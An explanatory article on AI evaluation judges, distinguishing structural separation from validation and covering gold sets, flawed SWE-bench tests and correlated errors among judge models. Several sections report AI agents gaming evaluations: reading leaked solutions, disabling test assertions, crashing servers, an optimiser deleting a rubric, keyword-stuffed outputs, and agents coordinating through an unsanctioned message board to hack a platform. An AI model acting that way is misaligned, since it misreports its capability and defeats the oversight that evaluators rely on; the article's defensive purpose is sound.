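# Independent judges in AI evaluation: separation, validation and what a gold set can show

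## What a judge is, and two ways it can be independent

Developers and researchers test how well an AI system works by giving it a set of tasks and grading what it produces. People can grade a few dozen outputs by hand, but for thousands they usually use an automatic method, such as a suite of software tests, a rule that compares each answer with a key, or a second language model that grades each answer against written instructions. Grading by language model is now the dominant way of evaluating language models, according to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026).

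A score is only as reliable as the grading behind it, so people who publish scores often describe the grader as independent. This can mean that the system being graded could not influence its grade, or that somebody has checked the grader's verdicts against labels the grader had no part in making. A grader can have one of these properties without the other, but readers easily take evidence for one as evidence for both.

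### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose an online shop has a support assistant, a language model that answers customers' questions about deliveries and returns. The shop has collected 1,000 of the assistant's answers and wants to know what share is correct. The assistant is the system under test, meaning the AI model or agent whose outputs somebody wants to grade.

Another language model, the judge, reads each answer and passes or fails it. A judge, or referee, is whatever issues the verdict on an output. It need not be a language model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, sorts graders into code, models and people. The shop's judge works from a rubric, a page of rules such as "a correct answer gives the return deadline that applies to this customer's order". The rubric is the criterion, the standard that a verdict should apply. In other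 evaluations, the criterion is an answer key, a test suite or a guide for annotators.

The same language model can be used to build several different judges. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system, defines the complete judging instrument as the model version, the prompt, the rubric, the scoring scale, the decoding settings (which control how the model picks its words) and the threshold that turns a score into a pass. Validation applies to that whole combination. If the shop validates its judge in February and switches to a newer model in March, the February validation does not cover the new judge.

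Suppose the judge passes 660 of the 1,000 answers. To check that figure, the shop draws 200 of the answers at random. Its staff label 120 of them correct and 80 incorrect, without seeing the judge's verdicts. These 200 labeled answers are the gold set, a sample of outputs with reference labels, usually from people.

| | Staff label: correct | Staff label: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 108 | 24 |
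| Judge fails | 12 | 56 |
| Total | 120 | 80 |

Two numbers describe the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that it passes, here 108 of 120, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that it fails, here 56 of 80, or 0.70. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write Z = 1 for a correct response and Ẑ = 1 for a pass, so that sensitivity is q₁ = Pr(Ẑ = 1 | Z = 1) and specificity is q₀ = Pr(Ẑ = 0 | Z = 0). Both numbers are needed, because a judge that passed everything would have a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0, and would give every assistant a perfect score. The shop's judge wrongly passes 24 answers and wrongly fails 12, so it passes 66% of the gold set, while the staff found 60% correct.

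All of this assumes that the staff are right. Ground truth is the correct verdict, and a gold label is somebody's attempt to record it. Lee and colleagues treat the two as the same. They take human evaluation as the ground truth and assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed protocol. That is a reasonable way to set up a statistical problem, but it does not allow for a mistaken label. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, separate the two. They write the judge as a function J(x, c) of an item x and a criterion c, and the correct verdict as y*(x, c). For the scientific claims they study, y* depends on the claim and its evidence, not on any annotator's opinion, although finding it takes annotators.

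Even experts' labels can often be wrong. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a test of medical answers, two physicians judged whether a response met each line of a rubric. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 items where both saw identical wording. If each of those items has one right verdict, at least one physician was wrong on about a quarter of them.

### Separation and validation

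Structural separation means that the system being evaluated cannot influence the judge, its criterion or its verdicts. An inspector can check this without reading any verdicts, by finding out who wrote the rubric, which model does the judging and what files the system could open.

Validation concerns whether a judge's verdicts are usually right and how we know, which only a count of errors can answer. A judge is validated if somebody has measured its error rates against labels that neither the judge nor its makers derived from the judge's own sources. A validated judge can still have high error rates.

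| | Error rates measured | Error rates not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Separated | Judges from a model family that neither wrote nor checked the test items, compared with human labels | Hidden software tests that reject working code |
| Not separated | A judge from the same developer as a model it grades, compared with physicians' labels | One model that writes a text, answers from it and scores the result |

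The hidden tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code around it, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests that it never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. One test suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working fix with a differently named function fails. Hiding the tests did not prevent this flaw, and a model that could read them would at least have known which name to use.

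SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are so strict that they reject correct code, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Separation was also imperfect in both benchmarks, though improving it would not have fixed the tests. OpenAI found that the models it tested had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems and solutions in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

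*JHealthBench-L* uses the reverse arrangement. The responses in its gold set come from models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and its protocol allows a grader from one of the same companies. The protocol measures the graders against the physicians' labels. When a grader shares a developer with an answering model, it also reports that model's rank under a second grader. A shared developer does not prove that the grader favours that model, but the arrangement cannot rule out favouritism, so evidence of the grader's fairness has to come from the measurements.

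*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of attempts to rewrite web pages so that AI search engines will cite them, describes the case with neither property. It warns about circular evaluation, most strongly for studies in which one model produces the rewritten page, the search engine's response and the score. Its remedies include using different model families to generate and to judge, and validating on a human sample, which are separate steps because doing one does not accomplish the other.

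A study can also do both and find that its judges perform poorly. Chen and colleagues tested whether seven judges could tell when scientific claims overreach their evidence, using small edits to the claims. They drew the generating, checking and judging models from three unrelated families, and human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. At a comparable level of steadiness, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered and changed it on only 31.9% of those that should have.

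That result also shows that a consistent judge is not necessarily accurate. Norman and colleagues found two judges that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but strongly favoured answers based on the order in which they were presented. Repeatability is useful, but it does not establish that a judge is separate or validated.

### Application errors and criterion errors

Validation counts wrong verdicts, and a wrong verdict can have two different causes. One of the shop's 1,000 answers went to a customer who asked on 10 January whether she could still return a coat that arrived on 1 December. The assistant told her no, because the 30-day return period had ended on 31 December. That answer is wrong because the shop extends the deadline to 31 January for everything it delivers in December, but the judge passes it.

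Suppose the rubric includes the December rule but the judge overlooks it and passes the wrong answer, perhaps because the answer is clear and its arithmetic is right. This is an application error, in which the judge misapplies a correct criterion. Now suppose the rubric's writer copied it from last year's policy page, which gave 30 days for every order. The judge follows the rubric exactly and passes the same wrong answer. This is a criterion error, in which the rubric, key or gold label is itself wrong, so applying it correctly gives a wrong verdict.

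Nobody can tell these errors apart from the verdict alone, and they need very different fixes. A stronger model or a clearer prompt may fix the application error but not the criterion error, which a stronger model may well reproduce more faithfully. To fix the criterion error, someone has to go back to the shop's actual policy.

Criterion errors are common enough that Anthropic advises against taking any score at face value until someone has read the transcripts. Its Claude Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational research, partly because the grading rejected "96.12" where the answer key had "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed the faults and the team gave the model a less restrictive software scaffold, so the grading explains some of the gain but not necessarily most of it. METR, a research organisation that measures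 AI capabilities, found that some tasks in its own benchmark told agents to reach a stated score but required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

A careful comparison with human experts can still miss errors in the rubric. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) checked its automated grader on 159 items, three for each of 53 diseases or conditions. Three chief physicians, none of whom had helped write the rubrics, assessed each response without seeing one another's judgments or the grader's, and their majority vote became the reference label. This is a strong design for testing whether the grader applies the rubric correctly. But the physicians judged whether each response met the rubric's criteria, so if a criterion called for an outdated treatment, they and the grader could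 agree perfectly that a response had met it. Catching that error would require a separate check of the rubric.

### How testing laboratories keep the two apart

Laboratories that analyse water or calibrate scales have the same two concerns, and their international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, addresses them separately. Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017) covers impartiality. A laboratory "shall not allow commercial, financial or other pressures to compromise impartiality". It must identify risks to its impartiality, including those from relationships such as common ownership or shared finances, and show how it eliminates or minimises them. The clause adds that such relationships do not always create a risk, which is also a sensible view to take when a judge and a system come from the same developer.

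The validity of results has its own clause, 7.7. EDQM's *Evaluation & Reporting of Results*, guidance from the European body for the quality of medicines, summarises its requirements as a procedure for monitoring validity, records that make trends detectable and, where practicable, statistical review. Meeting the impartiality requirements in clause 4.1 does not satisfy clause 7.7. The drafters also took care with "independence", the word that causes the trouble in AI evaluation. They deleted it from the list of terms related to impartiality that they took from an earlier standard for certification bodies, but kept "neutrality" and "freedom from bias".

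The standard's definitions roughly parallel the two kinds of error. Verification means objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements, and validation is verification where those requirements "are adequate for an intended use". By these definitions, the physicians who checked the clinical grader were doing verification rather than validation, because they took the rubric's requirements as given.

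Trevor Thompson, who helped to draft the standard, explains in BMTA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Ensuring the Validity of Results* (2021) why clause 7.7 has two parts. The first lists eleven checks, including blind samples and reference materials, most of which a laboratory can do by itself. If the written procedure is faulty and everyone follows it, these internal checks will give consistent results without revealing the fault. Repeatedly measuring a stable sample has the same weakness unless the sample has a certified value. The second part therefore requires comparison with somebody outside the laboratory.

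For an AI judge, the gold set has to supply that outside comparison. The shop's 200 labels came from people, not from the judge, but they could still repeat the judge's mistake. If the staff looked up the coat's deadline on the same old policy page that the rubric's author had copied, they labelled the assistant's answer correct, and the shop counted the judge's mistake as a success. Calibration here means measuring a judge's error rates on a gold set and using them to correct its scores. It measures how well the judge applies a criterion, but it exposes systematic errors in the criterion only when the judge and the gold set were not built from the same ground truth.

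## Separating the judge from the system it grades

The shop's judge is a different model from its assistant and runs from its own prompt, but the assistant's grade also depends on the rubric, the harness (the software that gives a system its tasks, collects the outputs and computes the score), how the shop tuned the assistant, and which answers the shop collected. A system or its developer can affect the grade through any of these.

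| Route | What closes it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The system can reach the answer key or the scorer | Scoring on a separate machine, with no answers in the system's files, its training data or any network it can use | The score holds up when evaluators rerun the tasks in a sealed environment |
| The system, or a program that tunes it, can edit the rubric or the harness | Read-only scoring files, and a separate party that approves and applies changes | The files match an approved copy before scoring, and an empty output earns no credit |
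| Developers train or tune the system on the judge's verdicts | A final grader and final test cases that played no part in the tuning | The improvement also appears under that other grader |
| The system or its developer affects which outputs the judge sees | A random sample from a complete log, and a rule for failed runs that evaluators fix in advance | Every task that the evaluators issued appears as a grade or as an exclusion with a reason |

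### Access to the answers or the scorer

Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describe two ways AI agents cheat on evaluations. In solution contamination, a model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a newer version of the code it is supposed to repair. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, for example by disabling the assertions a software test relies on.

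A search of CAISI's own past logs found that at least 0.1% of those for SWE-bench Verified contained a success due to contamination and at least 0.2% a success due to grader gaming. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit a particular software vulnerability, the figure for grader gaming was 4.8%, because some models crashed the server instead. All three figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cheating.

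Most of the remedies are ordinary computer security. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, includes a checklist that recommends running the scoring code outside the agent's container (the isolated software environment where it works), keeping reference answers out of the agent's file system, and copying its outputs elsewhere before inspecting them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* adds that evaluators can delete version histories that contain the solution. CAISI is moving its coding evaluations fully offline, but for cybersecurity tasks it still allows software installation and access to a list of approved sites, because a complete ban on internet access would also block legitimate work.

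Evaluators can easily be wrong about their own settings. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It discovered this by reading the others' published transcripts, since it found no clear statement of the preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation.

Reading transcripts is one useful check for cheating, and CAISI uses language models to do much of it. These reviewers became more reliable once CAISI gave them each task's intended solution, and CAISI combines several of them because a single one sometimes errs. But a model that looks for cheating is itself a judge and can miss it, so a review that finds no cheating is fairly weak evidence that the tested system had no access to the answers.

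Removing the access and running the tasks again is more convincing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on agents that review contracts and code, found that agents had a 100% pass rate when they could reach the answers, but their true capability was 68%. Wahi now also plants canary cases, whose reference answers no honest analysis would produce. A system that passes one has probably seen the answers, so the evaluator can notice a leak without knowing how it happened. Wahi acknowledges that the method would miss a system that cheated on the ordinary cases and deliberately failed the canary.

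Evaluators also have to test isolation, not just declare it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used a shared, unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face.

A sealed container does not stop a model from recalling answers it saw during training. To test for such recall, OpenAI gave its GPT-5 model the description, reference fix and tests of each SWE-bench Verified task and had it question three other models over 15 turns. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions did not reveal too much. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reproduced specific details of some fixes or task descriptions. The surest remedy is to use tasks that no developer has seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes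 a US government programme that does this by evaluating models on blind test data.

Runs of the same system can also interfere with each other. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) points out that even when a task and its grader are both sound, another run may have altered the state the grader inspects. If the shop tests its assistant on a practice database and one run cancels an order, the next run may get credit for a cancellation it never made. Resetting the database between runs prevents this, and repeating the tasks in a different order can show whether the reset works.

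### Authority over the rubric and the harness

Wahi's report also shows how damage to the criterion can improve a score. It concerns prompt-optimisation loops, in which one model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions, and the harness keeps whichever version scores best. In an early prototype, the optimiser rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability. The harness compared the judge's ratings with reference ratings of the same code. The mean absolute error was 0.96, meaning the judge's ratings were off by about one point on average.

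The optimiser then proposed a version of the instructions with a placeholder in place of the entire scoring rubric. Without a rubric, the judge returned loose prose with none of the rating fields. The harness could not read this, so its error-handling code gave every quality a default score of 3. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the automatic selection gate promoted this version as the best so far.

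When most reference ratings lie near the middle of the scale, a program that always gives the same middle rating can have a lower average error than a judge that reads the code but tends to rate it too high. Suppose the reference ratings of four codebases are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 4, 4, 3 and 5. The judge's errors are 2, 1, 0 and 1, an average of 1. A program that always answers 3 has errors of 1, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.5.

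In the system that Wahi built afterwards, called PROCTOR, no component both proposes and applies a change. It has four roles:

- The critic reads the failed cases and diagnoses the problem, but may not write any new instructions.
- The optimiser drafts a change from that diagnosis. It cannot run tests or apply its own draft.
- The teacher grades the draft against a rubric and can reject it, but cannot edit anything.
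- The orchestrator is the only component that can run evaluations, open files or apply a change, and it may apply only a draft that has passed the earlier checks.

Before the teacher sees a draft, the orchestrator runs fixed checks and rejects any draft that makes too many edits, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or changes the declared output format. The teacher cannot overrule a rejection. If a draft gets through, the orchestrator applies it, reruns the evaluation and reverses the change if the pass rate on the training cases has fallen.

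Dividing the roles would probably not have saved the rubric by itself. Even in the prototype, the optimiser only proposed the deletion, and a separate gate accepted it because the error had gone down. The prototype lacked a rule about which changes the gate could accept, such as the later check on the output format. Counting an unreadable answer as a failure instead of a 3 would also have removed the false improvement.

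Over about fifty rounds of optimisation, PROCTOR's automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Although the teacher was separate from the optimiser, it had approved six of these changes, which had also passed the fixed checks. Only the rerun showed that they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

All of this evidence comes from one author's report on ten small test suites. They had 9 to 100 cases each, mostly fewer than 20. Wahi ran each measurement once and used models from a single family. A model rather than a person produced most of the reference ratings for code quality. The report is also inconsistent about how the deleted rubric was caught. Its text says a human audit caught the deletion, but its table of automatic rejections includes the same incident. The report is good evidence that such failures can happen, but it provides little evidence of how common they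 are or how reliably PROCTOR prevents them.

Two checks on this route take little effort. The first is to compare the rubric, tests and scoring scripts with an approved copy just before scoring. CAISI notes that SWE-bench Verified typically goes further and resets its test files at that point, so any edits the agent made to them have no effect. The second is to run an empty output through the harness and check its score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools, counted empty responses as successes. In Wahi's prototype, an empty output would have received a 3, which might have revealed the faulty default before the optimiser found it.

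### Tuning a system on the judge's verdicts

A system can adapt to a judge without access to its files, because the verdicts carry information. In another of Wahi's loops, a judge compared an agent's explanations with reference explanations and gave certain keywords a lot of weight. The optimiser changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of those keywords. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

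The shop could cause the same problem by accident. If it rewrites the assistant's instructions every week and keeps the version its judge passes most often, it selects both for correct answers and for whatever makes the judge miss mistakes.

One common safeguard is a holdout, a set of cases that evaluators put aside before tuning begins. Wahi's largest suite had 81 cases for tuning and 19 in the holdout, and one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and 10.5 points on the holdout. The similar gains suggest that the new instructions were not just fitted to the tuning cases. Most of the other suites had fewer than 20 cases, and Wahi used no holdout for those. The remaining holdouts had between four and eight cases, so a single case moved the result by 12 to 25 points, and only a gross failure would be detectable.

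Even a large holdout would not have exposed the keyword preamble, because the same judge grades the held-out cases and would reward the same keywords there. Detecting this kind of gain requires a different grader, either a person or a judge that was not used in the tuning. If the score rises under the original judge and stays flat under the new one, the system has probably adapted to the original judge. A second model is useful only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses.

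PROCTOR does not fully close this route either. When the teacher rejects a draft, the optimiser receives the objections and keeps them in context for up to three attempts. Wahi concedes that a draft that succeeds on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better tailored to this teacher.

### Choosing which outputs to grade

The shop's 1,000 answers come from the assistant's log. Suppose the assistant can pass difficult questions to a staff member, and those conversations are not logged. An assistant that passed on more difficult questions would get a higher pass rate without answering anything better. A random sample from the log would not help, because it could not include the missing conversations.

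Crashed runs raise a similar problem. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and crashes on 20, its score is 60% when crashes count as failures but 75% when the harness drops them. Evaluators have to choose a rule before they see the results and then report how many runs it affected.

Evaluators also need a rule for scoring tasks on which a system cheated. CAISI suggests that they may find and discard the affected samples when violations are rare, and have the scoring system mark those samples as failures when violations are common. Suppose a system passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheated on 10 of the 60. Discarding those 10 leaves 50 passes out of 90, or 56%, while counting them as failures gives 50%. The difference is small when cheating is as rare as it was in CAISI's logs for SWE-bench Verified, but at higher rates discarding could noticeably favour a system that cheats mainly on the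 tasks it finds hardest.

An outsider can check all this only if the evaluator publishes the counts. Wahi states that one of 55 sampled code directories dropped out because it was too large for the model to read at once. By contrast, Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark without disclosing what the benchmark contained or how it was vetted.

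### Separate from the system and still wrong

Closing all four routes stops a system from influencing its grade, but graders also make mistakes on their own. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) separately records how far the agent exploited a weakness in the benchmark in each run and whether the score is misleading. When an evaluator gives credit for an empty file, the score is misleading even though the agent exploited nothing.

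The hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified are the best-documented case. The programmers who fixed each bug wrote the tests in the same change to check their own solution, so the tests may reject other solutions that work. OpenAI knew about this problem when it created the benchmark in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified.

The 138 problems in OpenAI's February 2026 audit were those that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. OpenAI found 59.4% of them flawed. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, like the suite that imports `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for functions that the description never requested. One problem came from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The problem description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover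 all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

The percentage covers only the problems OpenAI chose to audit, which o3 kept failing. Tests that reject good code make such failures more likely, so the other 362 problems probably have a lower rate of that fault. The selection also makes overly lenient tests harder to find, because o3 would usually have passed a test that accepts bad code, and the problem would not have entered the audit.

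According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts wrote a list of requirements for each task in the benchmark, and people verified that the tests were relevant and gave stable results. When OpenAI audited the benchmark in July 2026, it first ran an automatic filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the counts leave out any faults the filter missed.

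The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers picked these as the most common issue for 9.4% of the public tasks, while the agents and researcher put the figure at 4.1%. Such tests raise a model's score and overly strict tests lower it, so a reader cannot correct a published score by adding or subtracting 30 points.

OpenAI conducted both audits and develops models that these benchmarks grade, so it has some interest in finding that a failed task was the test's fault. Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI published its findings without the label for each task, so outsiders cannot recheck each decision. The published examples are easy to verify, though, and other sources offer some support. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, reports that one person audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow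 tests. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 failures by agents that operate a computer and found that the evaluator had wrongly rejected the agent's work in 16 of them (10.7%).

A flawed test can also increase the advantage a model gets from leaked data. One SWE-bench Verified task requires an `edit_only` parameter that its description does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning referred to the real project's release notes, where that parameter appears. A model that had never seen the project would probably have failed, however well it programmed.

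If an evaluation passes the checks on all four routes, readers can reasonably conclude that the system did not influence the score, but not that the score is right. Even if the shop closed every route, its judge would still pass the wrong answer about the coat, because the judge's mistake came from an old policy page, not from the assistant.

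## Checking whether a different model makes different mistakes

Evaluators most often separate a judge from the system it grades by choosing a judge from another developer. If the shop's assistant runs on one company's model, a judge from a second company has no stake in the grade and did not write the answers. But it may still make many of the same mistakes as the assistant, and it is likely to pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

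### Why models from different companies can share errors

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common on the web can end up in many of them. They also use similar methods to turn those models into assistants. Some use distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that students keep detectable traces of their teachers. Two companies' models could share such traces through a common teacher even if neither company has said so.

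These causes are plausible but hard to confirm, because outsiders can rarely inspect training data. Kuai and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can detect shared behaviour but not establish its source. An evaluator can still measure the overlap from the models' outputs. Shared wrong answers are more informative than overall agreement, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so two models are less likely to choose the same wrong answer by chance.

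### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. One of their datasets, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, has 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. Another, from a Hugging Face leaderboard, has 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

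If models chose among the wrong options at random, they would match 33% of the time on HELM and 12.7% on the Hugging Face questions. The actual averages were 60% and 42.3%. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and even unrelated test-takers would tend to pick those. Part of the excess therefore comes from the questions. This is still a problem for anyone relying on a judge, because the judge will pass a tempting wrong answer whatever the reason for the match.

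In a regression on the HELM data, accuracy had a larger effect on shared errors than having the same developer. When two models were both wrong, coming from the same company raised their rate of agreement by 2.2 percentage points, while each standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one from another company could therefore increase the overlap between the judge's errors and those of a strong system. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

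They then tested how this overlap affects grades. For each provider on HELM, they used its most accurate model as the judge and graded all the other models against the judge's answers. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same provider, and lowered the scores of more accurate models.

Suppose, for example, that a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the judge would answer 80 correctly. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. The judge passes the 55 answers that both got right, plus any wrong answer that matches its own. If they match on 60% of their joint errors, as the average pair did on HELM, that adds 9 passes, and the system scores 64 instead of 60. If they matched on only a third, that would add 5 passes, offsetting the 5 correct answers that the judge fails because it got those questions wrong, and the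 score would be 60.

In general, the inflation is the share of questions where the system and the judge give the same wrong answer, minus the share where the system is right and the judge is wrong. If the two models swap roles, the better one becomes the system and scores 64 instead of 80.

In this experiment, the judge relied only on its own knowledge. A judge with a sound rubric or answer key can catch an error it would have made itself, so the shop's judge does not need to know the December return rule if the rubric states it. The danger is greatest when the judge has to supply facts that the criterion leaves out.

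### How many judges a panel is worth

Some evaluators take a majority vote from a panel of judges, hoping that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows if every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how far real judges meet the independence condition. The panel had nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Kohli split each of three datasets into thirds by how much people disagreed on the items, then sampled 1,000 items per dataset, drawn equally from the thirds. Every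 item had labels from 100 human annotators, and the most common label served as the reference.

For each pair of judges, Kohli recorded which items each got wrong and calculated the correlation φ between the two records. If p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' error rates and p₁₂ is the share of items that both get wrong, then

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is the share of items both judges would get wrong if their errors were unrelated, so φ is 0 in that case. If the judges err on exactly the same items, φ is 1.

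The average φ then gives an effective number of judges. If each of k judges has errors with variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, the average of their errors has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. For n unrelated judges, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On MNLI, the main dataset, the average φ was 0.391, so n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The nine judges therefore reduced random error about as much as two unrelated judges would. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. Subsets of five judges already had an average n_eff of 1.96.

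All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, so a unanimous panel was wrong about one time in eleven. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong about once in 5,000 unanimous verdicts. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, barely more than the best single judge.

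| Dataset | Effective judges (of 9) | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy raised the MNLI result by only 0.2 points, and a model that combined the judges without gold labels did worse than the simple vote. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more correlated and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

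People appear to err more independently than models do. Drawing ten labels per item from a pool of 100, Kohli estimates an n_eff of 5.79 for human annotators on MNLI, and 4.78 and 4.03 on the other two language-inference datasets. But the reference label is the most common answer in that same pool, so a mistake that most people make counts as the right answer and cannot appear as a shared error. The human figures are therefore probably too high.

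### Whether disputed items exaggerate the overlap

Language inference is a contentious choice of task, because reasonable people often disagree about what a sentence implies. When nine judges all differ from a narrow human majority, they may have read the sentence in another defensible way. Kohli's figures partly support this objection. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which annotators disagreed most, and on 22, fewer than half of the annotators chose the reference label. On average, 35% of annotators chose the panel's answer on these 51 items.

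But the overlap remains when the labels are clearer. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, n_eff rose only to 2.67. Kohli also ran the panel on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses and the correct choice does not depend on an annotator vote. The panel was right on 92.7% of those items, but its n_eff was 1.99, lower than on any of the three language-inference datasets.

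Kohli also simulated judges that erred independently within each of three levels of human disagreement. The simulation explained only 6.8% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten levels. Items that people find easy can still be hard for language models, so these levels may miss some of the difficulty the judges share. The disputed items probably inflate the count of 51 and the 22-point gap on MNLI, but they do not account for the low effective number of judges.

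All four tasks have a small set of possible answers, so the errors of judges that grade long reports or code could overlap more or less than they did here. The judges are also older than today's leading models, and newer models' errors may be correlated to a different degree. However, Kim and colleagues found a link between accuracy and overlap that gives little reason to expect better models to err more independently.

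Kohli's results also agree with theirs that a shared developer matters little. Pairs from the same family had an average φ only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced n_eff to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

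### Favouritism and better answers

A judge can also score some systems more leniently than others. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, and family preference is the same tendency towards outputs from related models, usually from the same developer. Both are hard to measure, since a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better.

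One solution is to have people score each answer and then see what the judge adds. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models and had three human raters score each answer. The same nine models also scored the answers. In simplified form, their regression is

judge's score = δ + β × (human score) + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from another model in the judge's family).

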